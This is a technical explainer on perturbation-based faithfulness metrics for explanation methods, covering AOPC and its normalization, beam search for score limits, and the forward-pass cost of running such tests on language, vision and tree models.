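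Relying on few features may be a good property of a model, but Edin and colleagues argue that researchers should measure it separately, with entropy. For attributions $a_i$ that are non-negative and sum to 1, the entropy is $-\sum_i a_i \log_2 a_i$. Lower entropy means that fewer features account for most of the total attribution. The entropy is 1.85 bits for the first model and 1.16 bits for the second.

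Interactions between features also shift the range. Edin and colleagues' other two models treat the four features as two pairs. In the OR model, a pair counts if at least one of its features is 1, and in the AND model it counts only if both are. For features that are either 0 or 1, this means taking the larger or the smaller value of each pair:

$$f_{\text{OR}}(x) = 0.7 \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3 \max(x_3, x_4)$$

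$$f_{\text{AND}}(x) = 0.7 \min(x_1, x_2) + 0.3 \min(x_3, x_4)$$

In the OR model, the first removal never changes the output, because the other feature in the pair is still there. The best order removes $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, giving drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0. In the AND model, removing one feature of a pair removes the whole term. Removing $x_1$ and then $x_3$ brings the output to 0, and the drops are 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0.

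The table gives the lowest and highest scores over all orders, with the average for a random order.

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Random order | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First linear model | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Second linear model | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 |
| OR model | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 |
| AND model | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 |

The worst possible ranking for the AND model scores higher than the best possible ranking for the OR model.

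### Rescaling by the reachable range

Normalized AOPC (NAOPC) shows where a score lies between the two limits for the same model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}$$

This follows the algorithm in Edin and colleagues' paper rather than the paper's equation, which subtracts the upper limit in the numerator and would put every score between −1 and 0.

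An AOPC of 0.60 normalizes to 0.40 on the first linear model, 0.45 on the second and 1 on the OR model. A raw score of 0.60 cannot occur on the AND model. Normalizing sufficiency uses the same two limits, and the best normalized value is 0.

Normalization gives all models the same upper and lower limits, but the random baseline still differs between them. A random order has an average NAOPC of 0.5 in an additive model, compared with 0.33 in the OR model and 0.67 in the AND model, as the table shows. A NAOPC of 0.5 is therefore better than chance on the OR model and worse than chance on the AND model. An evaluator who compares models should also normalize the random baseline, which takes little extra computation once the limits are known.

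An NAOPC of 1 means that no other order scores higher on the removal test. The explanation may still be wrong, because the highest-scoring order is not always the most informative one, as the previous section showed.

### Searching for the limits

The exact version of NAOPC tries every order of deleting the features. Four features have 24 orders, but twelve have 479,001,600. Edin and colleagues give the number of forward passes as $N!$ for $N$ features, but fewer are enough. With a fixed replacement rule, the model's output depends on which features are missing, not on the order in which they were deleted. There are only $2^N$ sets of missing features, so an evaluator who stores the outputs needs 4,096 passes for twelve features. This is still impractical for longer texts, since 30 features have more than a billion sets.

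For longer inputs, Edin and colleagues adapt Zhou and Shah's beam search, which builds orders one feature at a time. With a beam size of $B$, one run keeps the $B$ orders with the highest total drop at each step. The highest final total divided by $N$ is the upper limit. A second run keeps the orders with the lowest totals and gives the lower limit.

A small beam can miss the true limit, as it can on the OR model. Removing any one of the four features first gives a drop of 0, so all four tie. If a beam of one happens to keep the removal of $x_3$, the best next step is to remove $x_4$, for a drop of 0.3, and the search ends with an AOPC of 0.40. A beam of four keeps all four first removals, so the search finds that removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together causes a drop of 0.7, and it reaches the true limit of 0.60.

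With 0.40 as the upper limit, the best ranking would get a NAOPC of 3.67. Beam search can make the range too narrow but not too wide, because each limit it reports is the score of a real order. A normalized score above 1 or below 0 therefore indicates that the beam was too small. Scores between 0 and 1 can also be wrong, without any visible sign of the error.

When the most damaging sets of features are nested, as Møller and colleagues' proof assumes, a beam of one finds the upper limit, ties aside. This is because adding the best single feature at each step leads to the best order. Nobody knows in advance whether the sets are nested. Edin and colleagues start with a beam of one and keep doubling it until the limits change by less than a chosen threshold twice in a row.

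To count the forward passes, note that at step $i$ each of the $B$ orders has $N - i + 1$ features left to try. Adding up the steps and doubling for the two runs gives

$$2 \sum_{i=1}^{N} B(N - i + 1) = B N (N+1) \approx B N^2$$

The true number is slightly lower because the first step extends only one empty order. For 100 features and a beam of five, the search takes about 50,000 passes, compared with 100 for plain AOPC.

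### What normalization changed on language models

Edin and colleagues tested twelve public language models with 66 to 124 million parameters, built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. Each had been trained on one of five data sets: three of reviews (Yelp, IMDB and SST-2), one of news labeled by topic (AG News) and one of sentence pairs (SNLI). They computed attributions with eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and DecompX, a method designed for transformers. They removed tokens by replacing them with the mask token, or with the end-of-sequence token for GPT-2, which has no mask token.

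The limits of 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp come from an exact search on 339 Yelp reviews of at most twelve features. Within each model, the limits also varied from review to review. On these short texts, a beam search of width five ranked the combinations of model and method in almost the same order as the exact search.

For longer texts, they compared the rankings before and after normalization with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that switch, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means no pair switched, and 0 means half did.

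| Data set | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

In most cases, normalization changed the order of the models much more than the order of the methods. For sufficiency on SNLI, however, the models kept their order while some methods switched places. The correlations for SNLI and AG News are coarse because only three of the models were trained for each task, and with three models a single switch lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

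#### Why the order of methods mostly survives

Normalization cannot change the order of methods on a single input, because it subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by the same positive number. Shanklin and colleagues rely on this fact when they treat two criteria as equivalent if they differ only by a shift and a positive rescaling that are fixed for each model and input.

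Averages over several inputs can switch, because each input has its own range. Take two methods and two texts:

| Text | Reachable range | Method A | Method B | A, normalized | B, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Average | | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

B ranks above A on plain AOPC, but normalization reverses the ranking. Plain AOPC gives more influence to texts where deletion order makes a large difference to the score, while NAOPC puts every text on the same scale. Neither is obviously the right choice. NAOPC can magnify trivial differences on a text with a very narrow range of possible scores. If every feature of a linear model contributes equally, all orders score the same and NAOPC is undefined.

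#### Longer texts

Normalization had a larger effect on the short texts. Edin and colleagues suggest that models use only a few words of a long text, so most removal steps change nothing and the limits of different models become similar. Adding 96 features with a weight of zero to each linear model has this effect. It raises the highest AOPC to 0.990 for the first model and 0.996 for the second, and lowers the lowest to 0.020 and 0.014. The gap between their upper limits shrinks from 0.15 to 0.006, although the models use the same features as before.

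#### Differences that remain

Attribution methods still scored higher on some models than on others after normalization. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX, the best method, had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the BERT model trained on IMDB but 0.44 for the RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Every other method also did worse on the RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model combines features in ways that break the methods' assumptions, such as the assumption that features act independently.

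Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) later found one such interaction inside language models. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, they describe how attention can behave like an OR gate. An attention layer mixes information from several positions, with weights that sum to 1. Suppose two positions have weights of 0.5 and both carry the value 1, so the output is 1. Disabling one shifts its weight to the other, so the output changes only when both are disabled. Methods that disable one component at a time, or follow the gradient, therefore underestimate the importance of both positions. The effect appeared in all the language models they tested, and a method that corrects for it outperformed existing gradient-based methods on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. This makes the suspicion about RoBERTa more plausible but does not confirm it,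 since the interaction is between attention scores and not directly between input words.

### What normalization costs

With a beam of five, finding the limits for BERT on an input of 100 features took about one minute on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. An input of 512 tokens, BERT's maximum, took about ten minutes, so a thousand such inputs would take a week. The limits do not depend on the attributions, so an evaluator can compute them once for each model and data set and reuse them for every explanation method.

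These times are a rough guide to other input lengths. If every token is a feature, going from 100 to 512 tokens requires 26 times as many passes, but the time rose only tenfold, perhaps because short inputs left part of the GPU idle.

Beam size can affect the number of passes more than text length does. On AG News, the limits did not settle until the beam reached 1,000. The median text there has 37 words, so the formula gives about 1.4 million passes, slightly more than for 512 features with a beam of five. Length cannot explain the large beam, because a beam of five was enough for Yelp and IMDB, where the median texts are longer, at 52 and 132 words. Edin and colleagues speculate that the AG News models respond only when several words are removed together, as the OR model does, but they did not test this.

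The search may also waste part of the beam. The published pseudocode treats two orders as separate candidates even when they have removed the same features. Removing the remaining features in the same sequence produces the same drops for both, so only the order with the better total so far can matter. Keeping one order per set of removed features would leave room for other sets and might allow a smaller beam.

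### A cheaper correction

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, had already proposed a correction that needs only one extra forward pass, on an empty input $\varnothing$. They divide by the "null difference", which is the gap between the model's score for the full text and its score for the empty one:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{f(x) - f(x \setminus r)}{f(x) - f(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{f(r) - f(\varnothing)}{f(x) - f(\varnothing)}$$

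Here $r$ is the set of selected words, and higher scores are better for both formulas. Carton and colleagues also limit the results to between 0 and 1. The second formula is the same as Basu and Chakraborty's NSR.

They applied these measures to words that people had highlighted as evidence. One data set contains Wikipedia comments, some of which are personal attacks. The classifier predicts "no attack" even when it gets no text, so an empty explanation for that prediction looks perfectly sufficient. After normalization, the words highlighted for "no attack" were barely more informative than an empty text.

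Carton and colleagues also found a problem with comparing models. RoBERTa was the most accurate of their four models, yet on five of the six data sets the highlighted words had worse sufficiency for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness could keep changing during training after accuracy had settled, so two checkpoints of one model may not be comparable either. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) adopts their normalization to compare models and tasks more fairly.

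Dividing by the null difference corrects for how far the score can fall, but not for how quickly it falls. The scores of all four small models fall from 1 to 0, so their null difference is 1 and dividing by it changes nothing. The AND model's worst ranking would still have a higher AOPC than the OR model's best.

Switching to another removal metric may not help either. Edin and colleagues expect the same problem with metrics that count how many features must be removed before the prediction changes, because a model that relies on fewer features will usually change its prediction sooner. For image models, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) proposes an "in-domain single-deletion score" designed for comparisons between models. By that measure, models built to be explainable did much better than standard ones.

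### When to normalize

Edin and colleagues recommend normalizing whenever comparing scores from different models, even if the models differ only in their random training seed. An evaluator also needs the limits to judge whether a single score is high, or to find the inputs that a method explains badly, because a low plain AOPC may simply reflect a low upper limit.

A score reported as normalized AOPC (NAOPC) may not be normalized. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) cites Edin and colleagues and reports "NAOPC" for six language models, but describes it as the average drop across deletion steps, which is plain AOPC. This makes little difference to the paper's comparison of explanation methods on each model, but it would matter to a reader who compared the numbers between models.

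Plain AOPC is usually enough to rank explanation methods on one model and one data set, though Edin and colleagues caution that they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions. If two methods have nearly the same average score, normalizing a sample of the inputs would show whether their order depends on how much weight each input gets.

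## Why the metric needs many forward passes

Each removal step takes at least one new forward pass, because for most models nobody can work out the output on an altered input from the run on the original. That run gives the output at a single point. A backward pass adds the gradient, which gives an estimate for nearby inputs:

$$f(x') \approx f(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \, (x'_i - x_i)$$

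*Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) uses this estimate to avoid running a network on every occluded input, assuming that each occlusion changes the input only slightly. That assumption fails for a perturbation curve because the removals accumulate, often until nothing is left. The estimate can fail even with one feature. The earlier function levels off at 1, so its gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, and the estimate predicts no drop when the evaluator sets $x$ to 0. The output actually falls from 1 to 0.

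Removing each feature separately and adding up the drops in output doesn't work either. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), removing either feature lowers the output by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, not 2. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that the result depends strongly on how many features the evaluator removes together, because neural networks are nonlinear.

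### Linear and tree models

In an additive model, removing a feature lowers the output by the same amount whatever else is missing. If $d_j$ is the drop caused by the $j$-th feature in the removal order, Hama and colleagues' formula for the area under the curve of such a model can be rearranged to give

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} (N - j + 1) \, d_j$$

The first feature removed counts in all $N$ steps, and the last counts only in the final step. For the linear example with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in removal order, the score is (4 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.75, the same as before.

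An evaluator who knows the weights therefore needs no forward passes, but an evaluator who can only query the model needs $N + 1$. These are one pass for the intact input and one for each feature, and they are enough to score rankings from any explanation method. The shortcut also works for logistic regression, where the evaluator adds up the drops in the logit and converts each total to a probability.

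The shortcut no longer works when features interact. Hama and colleagues extend their formula to any model by adding a term for each set of interacting features, but computing each term requires running the model on altered inputs. With $N$ features there are up to $2^N - 1$ terms, whereas measuring one curve directly takes $N$ passes.

Decision trees are nonlinear, but their structure allows an exact calculation of a related metric. Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, add random noise to the top-ranked features instead of removing them. They take the average squared change in the output for the top feature, the top two and so on, and average the results over all $d$ features:

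$$\text{PGI}^2 = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{k=1}^{d} \mathbb{E}\Big[ \big( f(x'_k) - f(x) \big)^2 \Big]$$

Here $x'_k$ is the input with noise on its top $k$ features. The usual way to estimate such an average is to draw the noise many times and run the model on each draw.

For a decision tree, the average squared change can be computed exactly, without random draws, because each branch compares one feature with a threshold. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if $x$ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, the input is $x = 0.1$, and the added noise is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The output changes only if the noise is below −0.1, which has probability 0.159, so the average squared change is 0.159. A hundred random draws would estimate this with a standard error of about 0.04.

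Larger trees work the same way. An input reaches a leaf only if each feature on the path falls within a certain range. If the noise is independent between features, the probability of reaching the leaf is the product of the probabilities of those ranges. Squaring the change in output produces a term for each pair of leaves, so the computing time grows with the square of the number of nodes. Gajewski and colleagues chose the square because the more common version of the metric, which uses the absolute change, does not seem to split into terms like these.

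They compared the exact calculation with random sampling on three data sets, including wine ratings and house prices. For a single tree, the exact calculation took about as long as 100 to 500 random draws, which gave an average error of 6 to 16%. For models with up to 40 trees, it took as long as 4,000 to 20,000 draws, which brought the sampling error below 2%. The exact method is therefore most useful for small models or when the evaluator needs very accurate values. It saves only the random draws, so it doesn't help when the replacement value is fixed. In that case, AOPC on a tree model takes one fast run per removal step.

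### Counting the passes

Neural networks offer no such shortcut, so the evaluator pays for every point on every curve. The number of forward passes for a comparison is

$$\text{passes} = D + D \times M \times L \times R \times Q$$

where $D$ is the number of inputs, $M$ the number of explanation methods, $L$ the number of removal steps, $R$ the number of random replacements at each step, and $Q$ the number of removal orders. The first $D$ is the run on each intact input, which all the methods share.

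Suppose an evaluator compares five methods and one random ranking on 1,000 texts, with 20 removal steps, a mask token as the replacement, and both removal orders. That takes 1,000 forward passes on the original texts and 1,000 × 6 × 20 × 2 = 240,000 on the altered ones, for a total of 241,000. If the evaluator instead uses random replacements and averages ten draws, the total rises to 2,401,000.

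The random baseline counts as another method in the formula, or as several if the evaluator averages several random orders. Basu and Chakraborty's 50 random sets therefore multiply the number of forward passes per measurement by about 50. The true total can be slightly lower than the formula gives, because rankings can share outputs when the replacement rule is fixed. For example, all rankings share the output for the input with every feature replaced.

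Evaluators can vary the number of steps, $L$, more than any other factor. The five *ERASER* cutoffs keep $L$ at 5 however long the text is, while removing one token at a time makes $L$ equal to the number of tokens. Longer texts then need more passes, and each pass takes longer. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the common estimate that a language model with $P$ parameters needs about $2PT$ arithmetic operations to process $T$ tokens. A curve with $T$ steps, each on a text of $T$ tokens, needs about $2PT^2$ operations, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation.

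### How long the first AOPC experiment took

In Samek and colleagues' experiment, the formula gives 5,040 images × 100 steps × 10 repeats = 5.04 million forward passes for one ranking method on one image collection, plus 5,040 passes on the intact images.

They report that two configurations took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores, but they do not say how many passes they ran or what a configuration includes. If a configuration is one ranking on one collection with all ten repeats, the workstation ran about 78 passes a second. If the 36 hours covered only one repeat, it ran about eight a second.

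The paper describes seven variants of its three explanation methods and also tests a random order. Running these eight rankings on three image collections makes 24 configurations, or about 121 million passes. At 18 hours per configuration, the full comparison would have taken the workstation 18 days. This total is an inference from the reported settings, but it is consistent with Samek and colleagues' remark that they chose 5,040 images as a compromise between a representative sample and computing time.

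### What engineering can save

#### Running the steps in parallel

Once the attribution has ranked the features, the evaluator can construct every altered input on the curve before running any of them, so they can run them all in one batch or spread them over many machines. With enough hardware, the whole curve takes little longer than a single pass, but the amount of computation stays the same.

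Occlusion involves similar runs, which Nakandala, Nagrecha and colleagues (2020) call "embarrassingly parallel" in *Incremental and Approximate Computations for Accelerating Deep CNN Inference*. They add that more hardware may be unaffordable, or impossible to use on a mobile device, and that renting it to repeat nearly identical computations wastes money.

Beam search is harder to parallelise because each step uses the previous step's outputs to choose which features to remove next. Zhou and Shah's explanation method and the search for the limits of NAOPC both work this way. The model can evaluate the candidates within a step in parallel, but the steps must run one after another.

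Zhou and Shah's running times show that evaluating candidates together is faster than evaluating them separately. For a 19-word sentence, a beam of 100 evaluates about 80 times as many candidates as a beam of one but took only about 11 times as long, probably because a single candidate leaves most of a graphics card idle.

#### Recomputing only the changed part of an image

Nakandala and colleagues also reduce the computation itself. In a convolutional network, each unit takes input from only a small neighbourhood of the layer below, so changing one patch of the image affects a limited area of the early layers. Their program, Krypton, stores the output of every layer for the original image. For each occluded image, it recomputes only the areas that the patch can affect.

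The results are exact, but the speed-up depends on the network. With a 16-by-16-pixel patch on a GPU, Krypton was 3.9 times as fast as ordinary batching for VGG-16 and 1.6 times as fast for ResNet-18. It was slower than recomputing everything for Inception-v3, whose many branches suit the technique badly. On a CPU, the speed-ups ranged from 1.5 to 5.4 times.

These figures are for a single patch, and the speed-up fell as the patch grew. On a perturbation curve, the missing area grows at every step, so the saving should shrink. An evaluator could avoid this by storing the layer outputs again after each step and updating them for the newest patch only. However, the steps would then have to run in sequence, losing the parallelism that a fixed ranking allows.

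#### Shorter inputs

Deleting words from a text instead of masking them shortens the input, so each forward pass takes less computation. If the evaluator deletes one token at a time until none are left, the altered texts average about half the original length, and the curve takes about half the computation it would with mask tokens. At the *ERASER* cutoffs for comprehensiveness, which delete at most 50% of the tokens, the saving is only about 17%.

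Running the steps in parallel can cancel this saving, because programs often pad the texts in a batch to the same length, and the padding takes computation too. Grouping texts of similar length can limit the loss. In any case, saving computation is a poor reason to choose deletion over masking, since the replacement rule can change which explanation scores best.

#### Reusing stored computation in language models

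A causal language model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. Later tokens draw on earlier ones through intermediate results called keys and values. If two inputs begin with the same tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are identical, so a program can compute them once and reuse them. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) argues that this reuse is exact except for tiny rounding differences. BERT doesn't allow it because it reads in both directions, so changing one token affects the results for every other token.

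An evaluator can reuse stored results only for the tokens before the first change. Suppose the evaluator removes "superb" from "a superb film about grief". The stored results for "film", "about" and "grief" were computed with "superb" present, so reusing them would let the removed word keep influencing the output.

Reuse still saves about half of the computation when the evaluator removes only one piece of text at a time. Liu and colleagues measure the effect of removing each sentence or paragraph from a model's context while keeping all the others. This takes one pass for each piece and one for the intact context. On average, half of the context comes before the missing piece, and the evaluator can reuse the computation for that half.

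Reuse saves much less work on a perturbation curve, because the gaps accumulate and the first gap moves towards the start of the text. If the top $k$ of $N$ tokens lie at random positions, the first gap is at position $(N+1)/(k+1)$ on average. In a 100-token text where a placeholder replaces each removed token, the unchanged text before the first gap averages about 50 tokens after one removal, 19 after four and fewer than four after twenty. Reuse avoids only about 3% of the work over all 100 steps, and about 16% at the five *ERASER* cutoffs.

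Reuse helps more when the evaluator leaves a long opening unchanged. If 900 tokens of instructions and examples come before a 100-token review, and only words in the review count as features, the model can process the first 900 tokens once and reuse the results at every step. That saves about 90% of the computation. The saving nearly disappears if the review comes first.

Software can reduce the benefit slightly. *Fairway* (Alikhani, Takbir and colleagues, 2026) describes how vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, stores keys and values in blocks of 16 tokens and reuses only complete blocks before the first difference. vLLM may therefore reprocess up to 15 unchanged tokens before the first gap.

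*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested vLLM's cache and found speed-ups from almost nothing to more than fivefold, depending on how much the inputs had in common. Turning the cache on also changed the generated text for 30 to 52% of prompts. Small numerical differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model generates, and the rest of the text may then diverge. An AOPC test that measures the probability of one fixed class should be less sensitive to these differences, but using the same cache setting for every method is safer.

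Some systems also reuse results after the first change and partly correct them. *Adaptive KV Cache Reuse for Fast Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026) describes one such system, CacheBlend, which recomputes the first layer in full and uses the differences it finds to choose which tokens to update in later layers. The output is approximate, which may be acceptable for answering questions. But an AOPC test measures how the missing token affects the rest of the text, so any effect that the correction misses would distort the score.

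### The cost of testing and the cost of explaining

The evaluator has to compute an attribution before testing it, and some methods need much more computation than others. A gradient explanation takes one forward and one backward pass. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) likewise reports that methods that propagate scores through the network need a single backward sweep. In Samek and colleagues' experiment, testing one such attribution took 1,000 forward passes, so nearly all the computation went into the test.

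Occlusion, LIME and estimates of Shapley values also need many forward passes to produce an attribution. For an input with 100 features, the table shows roughly what share of the total passes goes to testing the attribution. The shares are calculated by counting a backward pass as two forward passes and assuming that LIME uses 500 altered inputs.

| Explanation method | Passes to explain | Test with 5 steps | Test with 100 steps | Test with 100 steps and 10 random fills |
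|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 63% | 97% | over 99% |
| Occlusion | 100 | 5% | 50% | 91% |
| LIME | 500 | 1% | 17% | 67% |

Zhou and Shah's timings show a similar pattern for short texts. Their search with a beam of one needs about 380 model runs for a 19-word sentence, and LIME took more than 12 times as long. Measuring both comprehensiveness and sufficiency at every step needs about 40 runs, so it should take about 1% of the time LIME needs to produce the explanation.

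Occlusion can take far more forward passes than the table shows if the patches overlap. Nakandala and colleagues cite a case in which explaining one image took 500,000 passes, or about an hour on a graphics card. Even a 1,000-pass test would add only 0.2% to that.

When generating the attributions takes most of the compute, using fewer removal steps saves little, and the evaluator may have to use fewer inputs. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) tests LIME and KernelSHAP on language models with two AOPC-based measures, using only 200 randomly chosen inputs per data set "for computational reasons". The paper does not specify which part of the work required this limit, but both methods run the model on many altered copies of each input.

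The evaluator can save each attribution and reuse it, so testing under a second replacement rule or in the opposite removal order adds only the forward passes for the new test. Producing a random baseline ranking requires no forward passes, but testing it takes as many as testing any other ranking.

Counting passes also leaves out memory. A backward pass usually requires keeping the intermediate results of the forward pass, while the deletion test uses only forward passes and can discard them. Basu and Chakraborty left integrated gradients out of their tests on language models with 7 billion or more parameters because it needed too much memory, but they could still run the deletion test on those models with other explanations.

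## When the cost becomes impractical

Evaluators can convert a number of forward passes into a running time by using the estimate of $2PT$ operations per pass, which Gan and Isola (2026) also use in *Neural Thickets*. By this estimate, a deletion test on a very large model can be practical and take far less time than a finer-grained test on a much smaller model.

### A model with 70 billion parameters

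Suppose an evaluator compares eight explanation methods on a dense language model, which uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token. The test covers 1,000 inputs of 4,000 tokens each, with 20 removal steps. Placeholders replace the removed tokens so that the input length stays the same.

One pass takes 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 4,000 = 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations. The comparison needs 1,000 × 8 × 20 = 160,000 passes, or about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations. If a GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a pass takes 1.4 seconds and the comparison takes about 62 GPU-hours. The 1,000 passes on the intact inputs add less than 1%.

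The speed is assumed, and real speeds vary with hardware and software. The weights alone need 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so the evaluator would probably have to split the model across several GPUs. Splitting it leaves the total GPU-hours about the same, apart from the time the GPUs spend exchanging data. A machine with eight GPUs would finish in about eight hours.

The table shows what happens when the evaluator changes one or two settings.

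| Change to the example | Forward passes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160,000 | 62 |
| 5 removal steps | 40,000 | 16 |
| 8 billion parameters | 160,000 | 7 |
| 10 random fills per step | 1.6 million | 620 |
| 1 token removed per step | 32 million | 12,400 |
| 1 token removed per step, 8 billion parameters | 32 million | 1,400 |
| NAOPC limits for a single input, beam of five | 80 million | 31,000 |

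Removing one token at a time raises the number of steps from 20 to 4,000. This multiplies the compute by 200, so the eight-GPU machine would need about nine weeks. Testing the 8-billion-parameter model this way takes about 23 times as much compute as testing the 70-billion-parameter model in 20 steps. The beam search for NAOPC's limits would take the same machine more than five months for each of the 1,000 inputs.

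The number of steps, features and repeats therefore matters as much as model size. When a test is impractical to run, those settings are the first to check.

### What makes a model slow to test

#### Long inputs and long answers

With a fixed number of steps, the compute required grows in proportion to input length. At 32,000 tokens, the 20-step comparison would take about 500 GPU-hours, while removing one token per step from the same inputs would take about 800,000.

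These figures are too low for long inputs because the $2PT$ estimate leaves out the computation attention uses to compare each token with every earlier one. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the input length. For a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, which is typical for 70 billion parameters, they add about 4% to the total at 4,000 tokens, 30% at 32,000, and nearly 100% at 100,000.

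When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, each pass has to process the response as well as the question. If the question has 500 tokens and the response has 8,000, each pass processes 17 times as many tokens as the question alone, even though the evaluator removes tokens only from the question. Reusing stored keys and values doesn't help much, because the response comes after the removed tokens and its keys and values have to be recomputed.

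#### Video and volumetric images

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A video clip with 64 frames of that size contains 12,544. If the evaluator removes one patch per step, the clip needs 64 times as many passes as the photograph. If the network also processes all the frames together, each pass takes at least 64 times as much computation, so the whole curve takes at least 4,096 times as much. A medical scan with 224 points along each side divides into 2,744 cubes of 16 points per side, and under the same assumptions its curve takes at least 196 times as much computation as the photograph's.

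Using 20 steps for every input avoids the first multiplication but not the second. Larger features can also make the test more informative. Covering an object in one frame of a video may change nothing if the object is still visible in the next frame, so it makes sense to cover the same region in many frames at once.

#### Iterative generators

Some image generators start from random noise and refine it by running the same network many times. If each image takes 50 runs, a 20-step perturbation curve for the words of a prompt takes 1,000 runs, plus 50 for the intact prompt.

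The output is also an image instead of a score, so the evaluator has to choose how to measure the difference between each new image and the original. Every image has to start from the same noise, because changing the noise changes the image even when the prompt stays the same.

### Scoring a fixed response

Language models also generate their output iteratively, one token at a time, but a deletion test can avoid most of that work. The evaluator lets the model respond once to the intact prompt and saves the response. At each removal step, the evaluator measures how probable the saved response still is. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $n$ tokens, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, use the log-probability of the whole response:

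$$F(x; y) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ denotes the response tokens before position $t$. A causal language model computes next-token probabilities at every position in a single pass, so the evaluator can feed in the altered prompt followed by the saved response and read off all $n$ terms. Generating a new response takes about $n$ sequential passes, because each token depends on the previous ones.

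If the program stores keys and values, both approaches need about the same amount of arithmetic, but generation is much slower because each run reads the model's weights from memory to produce a single token. If the hardware reads 3 terabytes per second, reading 140 GB takes about 0.047 seconds, so generating a 1,000-token response takes at least 47 seconds. Scoring the same response after a 4,000-token prompt takes 1.75 seconds at the speed assumed above. Generating many responses in one batch narrows the gap because they share each reading of the weights.

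#### What regeneration measures

A new response shows what the model would have written without the removed text, which may be what a user wants to know, but it is hard to compare with the original. Shilpika and colleagues replaced individual prompt tokens with plausible alternatives, generated a response each time, and counted how many matched the original exactly. Replacing tokens with high attributions tended to produce fewer matches. But exact matching is strict, since a response that differs by one synonym counts as a mismatch.

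Alternatively, a human or another language model can judge whether the new answer is still correct. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) argue in *DEX-AR* that such judges can introduce their own biases and usually give only a verdict of right or wrong, so they score a fixed correct answer instead.

#### What a fixed response can hide

Fixed scoring also keeps the earlier part of the response in the input, which can hide the effect of a deletion. Suppose a question asks for seven plus five, and the saved response is "Seven plus five is twelve, so the answer is 12". If the evaluator deletes "seven" from the question and scores only the final "12", the score may hardly fall, because the response still contains "twelve". Scoring the whole response would capture the drop at its first word, "Seven".

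Long responses can dilute such a drop, depending on the formula. Suppose each of 100 response tokens has a probability of 0.9, and a deletion lowers one of them to 0.01. The sum of log-probabilities falls by 4.5, however long the rest of the response is. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACING THE EVIDENCE*, average the log-probabilities before converting the result back to a probability:

$$f(x) = \exp\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right)$$

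This score falls only from 0.90 to 0.86. They then undo most of the dilution by rescaling each curve to run from 1 for the intact input to 0 for the fully altered one.

### When a service returns only text

The evaluator needs the probability of each token in a saved response to score it. Shilpika and colleagues note that these probabilities are easy to obtain when the model runs locally, but not when people use it through a chatbot or a vendor's API. A service may return only the generated text, or it may give probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each position, which is not enough if the saved response contains a token outside that group.

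Without access to the model's probabilities, the evaluator can send the same altered prompt many times and count how often the model returns the original answer. If a one-word answer has a probability of 0.8, then 400 requests estimate it with a standard error of 0.02. At that rate, a 20-step curve would take 8,000 requests, compared with 20 forward passes on a local model.

Counting how often a response appears is impractical for long responses. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003 and would appear about once in 38,000 requests.

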